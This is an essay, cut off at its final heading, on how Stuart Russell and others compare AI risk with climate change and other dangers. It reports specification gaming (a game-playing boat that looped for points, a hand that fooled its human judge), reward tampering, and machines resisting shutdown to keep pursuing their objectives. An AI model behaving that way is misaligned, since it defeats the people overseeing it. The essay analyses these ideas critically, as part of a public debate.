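# Fear of AI and Fear of Climate Change: How Public Communicators Present AI Risk

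## What does it mean to fear AI as we should fear climate change?

In 2021 the British computer scientist Stuart Russell said that people should fear artificial intelligence (AI) the way they should fear climate change. He meant a mild fear about the coming decades, strong enough to make people act early. Anyone who warns the public about advanced AI has to describe a danger the audience has never experienced, and one way to do that is to compare it to a danger they already know.

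Stuart Russell made the comparison in BBC News' *Reith Lectures*, an interview with the journalist Rory Cellan-Jones ahead of the lecture series of that name. The BBC has commissioned these radio lectures almost every year since 1948, each time from a leading public figure. Russell was the first computer scientist to give them, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). He founded that centre at the University of California, Berkeley, where he is a professor. He and Peter Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook, which more than 1,500 universities use, according to *Stuart Russell*, a profile by Cambridge University's Bennett School.

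Cellan-Jones asked whether Russell wanted listeners to come away scared, inspired or determined. Russell said he wanted all three, and that "a little bit of fear is appropriate". He meant the kind of fear we have about the climate, which he immediately corrected to the kind we should have, and not the fear that one's laptop will turn murderous tomorrow morning. Some people, he said, see that it is a nice day and think no further ahead. He argued that a little fear makes people act now instead of waiting until it is too late, as the world did with the climate.

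That short answer contains four claims:

1. Advanced AI is a long-term danger of the same kind as climate change.
2. People discount such dangers because today looks fine.
3. Some fear makes people act in time.
4. With the climate, the world acted too late.

Opinion polls can help test whether people discount the danger, experiments can help test whether fear leads to action, and the record of governments can help test whether alarm brings earlier policy. Evidence could count against any of these claims, but no poll can settle how much fear people should feel.

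The world may have acted late on climate change for reasons other than too little fear. *A framework for classifying climate change questions used in public opinion surveys* (Kenny, Geese and colleagues, 2024) points to research on decades of organised disinformation by companies with an interest in fossil fuels, and to the consultants whom the industry paid to stress the costs of cutting emissions and neglect the benefits. Such opposition can delay action even when the public is frightened enough. If so, the late response to climate change is weak evidence that more fear would have brought an earlier one.

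Russell recommended only "a little" fear, but he thought the danger was serious. Earlier in the same interview, Cellan-Jones asked whether AI had reached a point of extreme danger, and Russell replied, "I think so, yes." He apparently thought a little fear would be enough.

### How an objective goes wrong

Russell told BBC News that AI consists of machines that perceive and act, and "hopefully" choose actions that will achieve their objectives. Much of the worry about advanced AI starts from the fact that a machine can be very good at pursuing the objective its designers gave it and still produce something they never wanted.

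OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early and simple case. Researchers at the company trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher numerical reward. A human player understands the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing.

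The program learned to steer into an isolated lagoon and turn in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and score was the measure the researchers had chosen.

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, call this behaviour specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues report having collected around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A designer can close that loophole by adding conditions,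 but it is easy to miss one. Asking people to judge the results doesn't remove the problem either. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it looked to the human judge as if it had succeeded.

None of this is frightening in itself, since anyone could have switched the boat off. The argument for danger needs two further steps, and Krakovna and colleagues give a version of each. The first is that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so a small error in the objective can matter more as systems improve. The second is that a very advanced system acting in the real world could tamper with its objective, which is a physical thing there, such as a file on a computer or a preference in someone's head. It could, for instance, take over the computer on which it runs and set its own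 reward high. This tampering was a thought experiment in 2020, and the argument for danger depends on it much more than on the boat.

Russell worries most about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or switch off AI systems that act against their interests. The worry grows as AI systems become more capable. Russell described general-purpose AI to BBC News as able to do almost anything a human can, and probably much more. A superintelligence would outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Losing control of such a system might cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future prospects. Writers on the subject call a risk of either outcome an existential risk.

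### Two senses of "long-term"

A danger can be long-term because it is far off, or because it takes a long time to build up. The two often go together, which makes them easy to confuse. An asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2150 is far off, but the harm would come in an instant. A drought under way this summer may have built up over several years.

Disaster planners care mostly about how fast a disaster builds up. *The Sendai Framework Terminology* (2017), from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines a slow-onset disaster as one that emerges gradually, such as sea-level rise, desertification or drought. Its examples of sudden onset include earthquakes, chemical explosions and the failure of critical infrastructure. Climate change is a slow-moving hazard in this sense because its causes come long before its worst effects. People also experience it as separate events.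 *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) lists strangely warm summers, forest fires in Sweden and submerged islands as "small bangs" that come from one central problem.

AI is harder to place, because Russell gave BBC News two reasons to pay attention to it, and the dangers they describe differ in timing and pace. The first was that existing algorithms, though nowhere near general human ability, can have a very large effect on the world when billions of them are running. That harm could build up gradually and was already possible in 2021. The second was that general-purpose AI would plausibly arrive within our lifetimes or those of our children. Russell then saw this danger as far off, but his forecast doesn't imply that it would develop slowly once the machines existed. If they come sooner than expected, the danger will no longer be distant, whether or not it is gradual.

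The distinction changes what "too late" means. When a hazard accumulates, each year of delay adds to the damage, but acting late is still better than acting later. With a sudden hazard, delay may do no visible harm until the damage is total. How far the comparison between AI and climate change holds given this difference remains an open question. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), a response to Russell's lectures, called information technologies an even bigger unknown than the climate crisis.

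Russell's complaint about the "nice day" fits the gradual kind of danger best. Climate change is hard to experience directly or even to detect with the senses (van der Linden, 2017, *Determinants and Measurement of Climate Change Risk Perception, Worry, and Concern*), so people can learn very little about it by looking out the window. According to UNDRR's *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters*, people often ignore gradual hazards until they become emergencies. In theory these hazards should be easier to manage than sudden ones, since they leave time to respond.

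According to Boin and colleagues, people in the United States were dying of AIDS for years before politicians spoke of it, and the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. They call this kind of threat a creeping crisis, which they define partly by the authorities' failure to deal with it sufficiently. A slow danger that governments handled well would not qualify, so cases like AIDS show that governments sometimes neglect slow dangers but can't show how often.

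### Fear, concern and salience

Fear is an emotional response to something a person perceives as dangerous. Some psychologists use "fear" only for immediate threats and "anxiety" for threats that are uncertain or in the future. By that usage, Russell was asking for mild anxiety, since he ruled out immediate fear with the laptop example.

Polls usually measure concern, or how worried people say they are when asked, rather than fear in the strict sense. Kenny and colleagues reviewed more than 315 survey questionnaires and found that the wording was fairly standard, asking how concerned or how worried people are about climate change. They distinguish this from asking whether climate change is a threat, and people can expect serious harm without being very worried about it. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2020), in *Political Orientation Moderates the Relationship Between Climate Change Beliefs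 and Worry*, used interviews from 2016 and 2017 with 44,387 people in 22 European countries and Israel. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant that climate change would be extremely bad for people across the world, the average answer was 6.8. Yet average worry was 3.06 out of 5, where 3 meant "somewhat worried". The correlation between expecting bad effects and being worried was only 0.29, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together.

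Comparisons over time have the same problem. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, which runs the global World Risk Poll, contrasts 2007, when a Gallup poll found few people around the world worried about climate change, with 2019, when over two-thirds saw it as a threat. Opinion very probably did shift, but "worried" and "saw it as a threat" are different measures, so some of the apparent change may come from the wording. Differences in wording can also distort comparisons between polls about AI and polls about the climate.

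Pollsters use "salience" to mean how high an issue ranks when people must choose among many. They usually ask for the most important problem facing the country. Someone may be very worried about the climate and still answer "the economy", and both answers can be sincere. Even a high rank proves less than it seems to, because respondents give up nothing by naming an issue. Kenny and colleagues report that support for climate policies falls when survey questions mention what the policies would cost.

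Of these, concern is the easiest to find but the least sufficient for Russell's purposes, because he wanted a feeling that makes people act. Gregersen and colleagues cite earlier work in which personal worry was more closely associated with support for public action on global warming than less emotional judgements of the risk were. This is encouraging for Russell's view, but the association can't show that worry produced the support.

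### What framing is

To compare AI with climate change is to frame it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave the definition that suits the case best. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more prominent in a text, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. A single frame need not do all four. His example is the Cold War frame in American news, which picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended support for the other side. What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. (Entman calls the added prominence "salience" too, but he means how noticeable a piece of information is within a message, which has nothing to do with the ranking of issues in a poll.)

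Entman takes the best-known demonstration from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The expected number of survivors is 200 either way, and 72 percent chose the certain option. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under that option, 22 percent chose it.

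The result shows that wording can reverse a choice when the facts stay the same. But comparing the danger of AI to that of climate change also adds a claim about the world, which listeners may reject, so the result doesn't show that the comparison will persuade anyone. Entman warns that a frame in a text is not guaranteed to affect its audience, because people interpret it through the ideas they already hold.

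His four functions are still useful for analysing Russell's remark. The problem is a long-term danger, the cause is short-sightedness, and the words "should have" express the moral judgement. The climate comparison emphasises delay but leaves out rivalry between superpowers. Earlier in the interview, Russell had told BBC News that the outcomes could be the worst possible if general-purpose AI emerged amid such rivalry, and a comparison with nuclear weapons would have kept attention on it. The editors then framed the interview again by promising in the headline to explain "why people should be scared", when Russell had asked for a little fear.

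The remedy is the least developed part of Russell's answer. He wanted people to act now, but he named no action. The Center for Human-Compatible AI had announced that his lectures would propose a new model of AI, in which machines learn about human preferences and defer to them. That work would fall to the people who design AI systems, and it is not clear what a frightened radio listener was supposed to do.

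## How does Stuart Russell explain the danger to the public?

In more than a decade of talks, articles and interviews, Russell has explained the danger of advanced AI by comparisons with climate change, aliens, gorillas, King Midas, an asteroid and an aeroplane. He used most of them to answer a particular objection, and they are clearest to someone who has that objection in mind. Nearly all of them mislead if a listener takes them much further.

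### An email from aliens

In November 2013 Russell gave a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London to an audience of mostly retired people without scientific training. In *Human Compatible*, his book on AI for general readers, Russell (2019) recalls offering them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity: we all die from an asteroid, a pandemic or a climate catastrophe; we gain eternal life; we invent faster-than-light travel; a superior alien civilisation visits us; or we invent superintelligent AI. Russell picked AI because it could help people avoid physical catastrophes and achieve eternal life and faster-than-light travel, if those are possible. He therefore already considered AI the bigger event eight years before he compared it with the climate for the BBC, though he was counting the good it might do as well as the harm.

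He then asked the audience to imagine that the aliens had announced they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He said there would be pandemonium, but that the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI was "underwhelming". For a later talk he turned this into an email exchange, which he prints in *Human Compatible*. The aliens write to the United Nations to say they are coming and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

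The joke is a good answer to anyone who thinks a danger several decades away can wait, because nobody would say that about the aliens. Russell notes that superintelligent AI is much more likely to arrive than aliens are, and that people have some say over it. The second difference matters a lot. Aliens would come whatever we did, so we could only prepare, but superintelligent AI will come only if companies build it and governments let them. A listener who thinks of it as an arrival may forget that people could also delay or prevent it.

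The out-of-office reply also makes the problem look like inattention. The head of one AI company gave Russell a different explanation, Whitworth reports in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, a December 2025 interview for the Times. This executive, whom Russell didn't name, was frightened of the technology but believed that any company that slowed down would lose its place to a rival. More attention alone would not solve this problem of competition.

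### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who has led AI work at Google and Baidu, once said that worrying about superhuman AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied in a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, that the right time to worry depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the danger comes. He gave the example of an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. If astronomers found one, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution.

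If a danger is T years away and the remedy takes P years to develop and apply, work has to begin within T − P years. For example, if an asteroid will hit in 50 years and deflecting it takes 45, work has to begin within five years. When nobody knows P, as with AI, it is safest to begin at once.

Russell also objected that Ng's Mars analogy was misleading. Nobody was about to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were already spending heavily on more capable AI. Russell wrote that a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe on arrival.

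Russell's point about the spending holds up well, but his asteroid analogy is weaker. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, and engineers would know what sort of object they had to deflect, but nobody in 2019 knew what an advanced AI would look like. Russell has since acknowledged this. He told a summit in India in November 2026 that around 2020 the field found a completely different way of making intelligence, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. Some of the earlier safety work therefore concerned machines that companies never built. This is the best case for Ng's side, since early work on an unknown technology may be wasted. But at the same summit Russell put human-level AI one to four years away, as Mint reports in *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*. If he is right, anyone who waited for the technology to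 become clear has very little time left to prepare.

### Gorillas and chimpanzees

In *Human Compatible*, Russell explains the danger through what he calls the gorilla problem. The ancestors of humans and gorillas split about ten million years ago, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. The problem is whether people could keep control of their own future alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. The comparison doesn't require a malicious machine, because humans endanger gorillas without hating them.

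Russell also uses chimpanzees to answer Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied in his 2019 article that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, but this has done them no good. He thinks an off switch would not help us, because a superintelligent machine would have foreseen the attempt to use it. He compares saying "just switch it off" to saying that one can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares.

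The gorilla comparison shows only that the less intelligent party would be at the other's mercy. Gorillas didn't design humans, and our ancestors competed for food and territory, while a machine need not have inherited any such drives. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has made this point, saying that AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody builds it in. Russell answers that nobody has to, because a machine with almost any objective will fail to achieve it if someone switches it off, and so has a reason to stay on. That may be right, but it is an argument about objectives, separate from the gorilla comparison.

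By September 2026 Russell was using the ape comparison to make a different point, that people might be unable to foresee what a superintelligence would do. Asked what a loss of control would look like, he said that chimpanzees could not explain how humans might make them extinct, because they cannot comprehend nuclear weapons (NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*). He may be right, but if nobody can describe the danger, a failure to describe it no longer counts against the theory, and sceptics have nothing to test. Russell did then give examples, such as AI systems that provoke a nuclear war by faking signs of a missile launch.

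### Midas, carbon dioxide and oil

Russell explains the danger with the myth of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and whose food and drink then turned to gold too. The myth illustrates the same fault as the boat-racing game, in which the machine achieved the wrong objective. Russell (2019) wrote in the New York Times that "we lose" if people put the wrong objective into a machine more intelligent than they are.

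Unlike the myth, Russell's New York Times article gives an example of a respectable wish going wrong, rather than a greedy or foolish one. A superintelligent climate-control system must return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level, and it calculates that the way to do this is to get rid of people. Many readers would approve of that objective, but it leaves out nearly everything else they care about.

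The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, quoted in Prospect, finds such stories illogical because they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains yet stupid enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made a similar objection. Russell replies that the machine need not misunderstand anything. It may know that people object to its plan, but its objective does not include their objections. He wrote that a self-driving car that becomes a better driver will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

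This answers Pinker's charge of stupidity, but the story is too short to explain how the climate-control system got the means to kill everyone or why its owners noticed nothing until then. The story is also an odd choice for an audience that worries about the climate, because it presents AI as a climate remedy gone wrong. Dihal (2020) pointed out in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review of the book, that AI was already improving weather forecasts and climate projections.

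The Midas story also no longer explains the whole danger. It fits machines whose designers give them an explicit objective. Russell said in November 2026 that companies now make "imitation humans" by training systems on what people have written and said. Those people want to be rich, to stay alive and to have power, so he expects the systems to acquire the same aims. Nobody asked for these aims, even in a careless wish like Midas's. Companies still train these systems further with rewards, so the problem of badly chosen objectives remains.

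"Think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system," Russell told John Thornhill of the Financial Times, in a column that the NZ Herald reprinted. This is his most provocative example of a bad objective. He describes the industry as a machine with human parts, which people set up to maximise profit and which outwitted the rest of the human race. The example at least partly answers the argument that no machine has ever killed millions of people, since it shows a powerful system already pursuing the wrong goal.

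The weak point in comparing the fossil fuel industry to an AI system is that the industry is made up of people. Executives and their consultants can understand the harm, hide it or resign, and courts can hold them to account. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, Russell thinks it silly to blame corporations when "we're the ones who wrote the rules". But companies lobby to influence those rules. And if the industry did outwit everyone, that is another reason to doubt that a little more fear would have brought earlier action on the climate.

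### The aeroplane that never lands

Russell told Whitworth that a future with AI systems more powerful than us is like boarding an aeroplane. Passengers trust that somebody has checked it, but this one will carry the whole world, never land, and have to work perfectly for ever without a test flight.

Russell uses the comparison to answer the hope that engineers will correct mistakes as they find them. Most technology became safe that way, but the method works only if people survive the mistakes. Pinker has argued that the safety culture of advanced societies will handle the risks of AI. Russell replied in the 2019 article that a safety culture consists of people who point out how things could fail.

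Unlike an aeroplane, which takes off at a definite moment, AI has been coming into use gradually. Companies release one model after another, and testers find faults in each. The aeroplane comparison depends on there being a last safe moment to turn back, and people disagree about whether there will be one. It also sets a standard of absolute certainty that no real aeroplane meets.

In September 2026 Russell told NDTV that manufacturers cannot sell an aeroplane until they have met the safety requirements, and that he wants the same for AI. He was more cautious in a 2026 Handelsblatt interview, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* ("It's time to get rid of the CEO"). There he said that companies should have to prove their systems safe and beneficial, but admitted that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aeroplane and hard to define for AI. A regulator would need that definition before it could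 enforce such a requirement.

### The risk arithmetic

In Whitworth's interview, Russell also tried to quantify how far AI falls short of acceptable safety. He said that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, they should accept only a one in 100 million to one in a billion chance of extinction. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

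Whitworth lists what the heads of three AI companies have estimated: 10 percent from Sundar Pichai of Google, 20 percent from Elon Musk of xAI and 25 percent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Dividing the lowest and highest of these by Russell's tolerances gives far larger results than his:

- 0.10 ÷ 0.00000001 = 10 million
- 0.25 ÷ 0.000000001 = 250 million

By that calculation, AI is 10 million to 250 million times too dangerous. The bottom of the range is 100 times Russell's lower figure, and the top is 250 times his upper one.

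His figures would be correct for a risk of one in a thousand, which none of the three gave. The gap most likely arises because the meltdown standard is a probability per year, while the executives gave a single overall probability with no time period. Spread evenly over a century, a 10 percent risk comes to about 0.1 percent a year, and dividing that by the two tolerances gives almost exactly 100,000 and a million. It is unclear from the interview whether Russell did this conversion in his head or made a mistake.

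If Russell did convert the 10 percent to an annual risk, his answer depends heavily on spreading it over a century. Over ten years, the risk is about 1 percent a year, and the answer becomes one million to ten million. Spreading the risk evenly also makes more sense for a reactor, which could fail in any year of its life, than for a technology whose danger Russell compares to a single take-off.

There are other mismatches. Whitworth describes the executives' figure as the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity, which covers more than extinction. The executives' estimates are personal guesses about future systems, whereas engineers can work out the odds of a meltdown partly from how often components fail. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, from November 2026, Russell said the executives put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50 percent if they succeed in building superintelligence. That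 is clearer, but it leaves out how likely they are to succeed.

Correcting the bad arithmetic still leaves AI far above Russell's limit, so the errors don't defeat his argument. Even an estimate of extinction risk as low as one in 100,000 would be a thousand times the looser tolerance. A critic would do better to ask whether a standard for reactors suits a technology that might also save a great many lives.

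### From "further off" to one to four years

In 2015 Russell spoke mainly to other researchers, even in public. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) reproduces his summary of a public lecture in Cambridge that year. He asked whether people should be concerned about the dire warnings in the news, and argued that the field of AI needed a fundamental reorientation. That October, in the World Economic Forum's *Emerging Technologies* (2015), he treated autonomous weapons as the near-term threat and lost jobs as the medium-term one. He placed human-level AI "further off", after several breakthroughs that nobody could predict, but thought it would be crazy to be complacent.

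He was still relaxed about timing in *Human Compatible*, where he wrote that success in the next few years was "quite unlikely". His article of the same year described the risks as neither minimal nor insuperable. A journalist who interviewed him around then, in another piece carried by the NZ Herald, half expected him to offer a cup of tea with the sense of imminent doom. In 2021 he told Whitworth that his worry was not a "visceral fear" and likened it to how he felt about climate change. In the BBC interview he prescribed the same mild emotion for other people.

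In May 2023, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Russell said that the stakes "couldn't be higher" (Freeman, 2023, *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against 'existential threat'*). He told TIME the same year that general-purpose AI now seemed likely to arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe. On balance, though, he felt more optimistic than he had ten years earlier, because more than 30,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a pause and governments had begun to listen.

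When Whitworth repeated the question in December 2025, Russell answered that the danger "feels quite a lot closer". That describes how near the danger felt, but doesn't tell us whether the fear had become visceral. In the same conversation he doubted that chatbots would lead to human-level AI, thought they might have reached a plateau, and gave a 75 percent chance that the AI investment bubble would burst. He hoped for a decade of respite. Eleven months later he was talking about one to four years. He cited mathematics, saying a single OpenAI system had solved 400 important problems in a few days. He also admitted, according to the Hindustan Times, that as an outsider he didn't know how far the companies' latest models had got.

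Russell's image of driving toward a cliff shows how his argument changed. In *Human Compatible*, he mocked researchers who denied that AI could ever succeed. He compared them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff with all of humanity on board and promises that the fuel will run out first. In September 2026, after Amodei proposed slowing down, Russell told NDTV that slowing by itself means driving at the cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted a barrier that a company could pass only after showing that its system was safe. He thought Amodei was really asking for the same thing.

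The catastrophes he describes have also become stranger. In 2025 he suggested that a superintelligence might suck the heat out of the atmosphere and freeze everyone in 20 minutes. In November 2026 he told NDTV that one might block the sun's radiation for a few days or remove the oxygen from the air. He offers these as guesses at methods humans may not understand, but no known physics makes them practicable, and they are easy to laugh at. He also told NDTV about a slow catastrophe that he said was already happening, in which people hand over more and more of their work to machines and lose the ability to do it themselves. This one is less dramatic, and listeners can compare it with what they see in an ordinary office.

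Russell's recent warnings are more frightening than his BBC remark, but they also give voters more to act on, at least in principle. In Paris in February 2026 he spoke of "flashing warning signals" and said that he and his colleagues had to inform and mobilise public opinion so that politicians would protect people (The Straits Times' *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says*).

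### Terminators in the *Telegraph*

Journalists have sometimes made Russell sound more alarming than he was. At a meeting of the World Economic Forum, someone asked him when superintelligent AI might arrive. He guessed within his children's lifetimes, and stressed that this was off the record, under rules that forbid participants to say who said what. According to Dihal, who takes the story from *Human Compatible*, the Daily Telegraph cited Russell less than two hours later in an article with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots.

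The newspaper used Russell's own estimate but added pictures of Terminator robots, which changed the explanation of the danger. A Terminator is a hostile machine with a body and a gun, whereas Russell was worried about a machine that competently pursues a badly chosen objective. A reader who took the pictures seriously would conclude that AI is safe as long as nobody arms it or makes it hostile.

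Other reports from the Forum's meetings in Davos differ widely. Youth Time's *Will machines overtake humans* reported Russell's prediction that robots would overtake humans "during the near future", which is much sooner than a child's lifetime. Carter (2015), in *Artificial intelligence future wows Davos elite*, opened with his description of a robot that can do the laundry and mentioned that the rosy picture came with a warning. According to CSER's *Stuart Russell on AI in the news*, Russell used one Davos interview to distinguish news about jobs from news about whether very capable machines would share human values.

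Russell himself, as well as the press, has linked AI with killer robots. In 2017 he instigated the film *Slaughterbots*, which shows small autonomous weapons hunting people. Such weapons don't require superintelligence, and he campaigns against them for separate reasons, but a viewer could easily mistake the two dangers for one. The *Reith Lectures* covered both. The New Statesman (2021) opened its review with robot overlords and called the lectures "funny, accessible and deeply terrifying", though Russell had asked for only a little fear.

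### What the reviewers objected to

Prospect's reviewer thought Russell had taken a middle course between optimism and doom, but doubted that anyone knows what "general-purpose intelligence" means. No known mind is a set of abilities that an engineer could add or leave out, so a machine with all our skills might also need something like our feelings. The reviewer also wondered whether a machine that couldn't attune itself to what people want would deserve to be called superintelligent. Perhaps it wouldn't, but it would be just as dangerous if we called it something else.

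Russell proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, should begin uncertain what they are, and should learn about them from human behaviour. The same review compared this remedy to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov invented largely to write stories about how they fail. Thornhill raised the harder problem that people disagree about what they want and change their minds. A machine that consults people therefore still needs a way to decide whose preferences to follow.

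Alex Leveringhaus, an ethicist of war at the University of Surrey, objected to Russell's lecture on weapons. He said that the technology exists and that the discussion now has to be about ethics, politics and the law (University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*). A similar objection applies to Russell's images of superintelligence. The Midas and gorilla comparisons explain why a machine might be dangerous, but they leave out rival companies and governments.

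Dihal argued that too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about unfair algorithms and the electricity that AI consumes. Dihal thought the next generation was more likely to end up rubbing sticks together after catastrophic warming or a world war than to suffer from a superintelligence. Russell uses the climate to make AI risk easier to grasp, whereas Dihal sees the two as competing for attention. The part of Dihal's argument that assumed superintelligence was remote looks much weaker now than in 2020, but the concern about unfair algorithms never depended on that assumption.

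## What other dangers do public figures compare AI with?

In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said he wouldn't like to devalue climate change, but that AI "might end up being more urgent", according to Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*. Hinton later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind today's AI. Unlike Russell, who had used climate change to show how people ought to feel about AI, Hinton used it to show how much harder AI would be to deal with.

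Hinton said it is very easy to recommend a remedy for climate change, because people only have to stop burning carbon, but with AI it was "not at all clear what you should do". The climate remedy has been much easier to recommend than to carry out. An open letter had just asked for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, and Hinton called the idea "utterly unrealistic". *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) reports that he told CNN China wouldn't stop if the United States did. Climate negotiators also have the problem of getting rivals to agree.

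The headline of Daniel's article changed "more urgent" to "a bigger threat", which is a different claim. Hinton seems to use "urgent" to mean that a danger will come soon. In an interview with Zhao (2025), he said that people misusing AI was "more urgent" than machines taking over, even though he had gone public mainly to warn about a takeover.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

Later that month Hinton signed the best-known comparison, a 22-word sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The signatories called for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority" alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Russell, fellow neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement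 Press Release* (2023).

The sentence ranks AI among other dangers but doesn't recommend any specific action, which probably helped the organisers collect signatures. Hinton had dismissed a pause and Bengio had signed the letter asking for one, yet both could agree that the risk deserved priority.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, explained the two examples in the press release. He said the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, so it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. He cited nuclear war as a risk that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce. He also wanted people to discuss AI as nuclear scientists had discussed the atomic bomb before anyone built one. But the cooperation on nuclear risk came after the bomb was built, when governments could see what it did and count their rivals' weapons. He was asking for the harder task of cooperating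 on a machine that nobody had built yet.

Hendrycks used the nuclear example differently when he spoke about competition. He said companies were building powerful technologies that they didn't know how to control, and that "we did the same with nuclear weapons" (Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*). Here the nuclear arms race is an example to avoid. The nuclear comparison can therefore serve as a model or a warning, and a listener who hears only "nuclear war" has to guess which one the speaker means.

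The press release mentions climate scientists among the signatories but doesn't explain why the sentence leaves out climate change. Readers suggested reasons in the comments on *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, a post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One thought AI was more like pandemics and nuclear war because far fewer people and organisations were involved and the harm might come abruptly. Another expected a climate comparison to draw attacks from people on the American left, who would think it belittled climate change, and from people on the right, who would conclude that AI risk was just as fake. A third thought many people would refuse to sign a sentence that put AI on a par with climate change.

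Someone else in the same discussion wished climate change had been included, because they thought it was the one major risk the world was handling well. On this view, giving AI as much attention as pandemics was a modest goal. Russell had chosen climate change for the opposite reason, as a danger the world dealt with too late. Another reader suggested the ozone layer, but someone replied that this would make AI look trivially easy, since substitutes for the harmful chemicals already existed and only a few hundred factories had to change.

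Some people brought up climate change in response to the CAIS statement, although the statement doesn't mention it. The research group Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. In a follow-up study, 36 percent of those who disagreed said that other priorities mattered more, and many of them named climate change (Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*). A critic quoted in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* objected to putting AI "on the same level as climate change and pandemics". Mentioning climate change might have won some of these people over or annoyed them more. Finding out would require an experiment with two versions of the statement.

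### The asteroid in *Don't Look Up*

In the film *Don't Look Up*, scientists find an asteroid on course to destroy the Earth and have a workable plan to deflect it, but gossip, lobbying and political convenience get in the way. The physicist Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, wrote that people were now living through this film, with superintelligence as the asteroid. Russell used an asteroid to discuss when to start work, while Tegmark used one to discuss the excuses people give for not starting. Some people say there is no asteroid, and others say that it won't hit for a long time or that mentioning it distracts from more pressing problems. Some, as in the film, don't want to deflect it because it is valuable.

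*Don't Look Up* was meant as a satire of the response to climate change, as Tegmark acknowledges, so his comparison of AI to the film is partly a comparison to climate change. He thinks the film fits AI even better. He sees a difference in timing, though, calling superintelligence "even more short-term" than climate change.

A real asteroid, like Russell's aliens, is nobody's fault, so the film works best as a comparison with AI where its characters want the asteroid to land. Tegmark does blame people in the rest of his article. He says the industry ignored four precautions: not teaching a powerful AI to write code, not connecting it to the internet, not letting outside programmers build on it, and not starting an arms race. He adds that no company can pause alone.

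His opening comparison is more doubtful. He asks readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, and says that half of AI researchers gave AI such a chance in a survey. Astronomers could calculate the danger, as with Russell's asteroid, but the AI researchers were giving an opinion, which is useful but much weaker evidence.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

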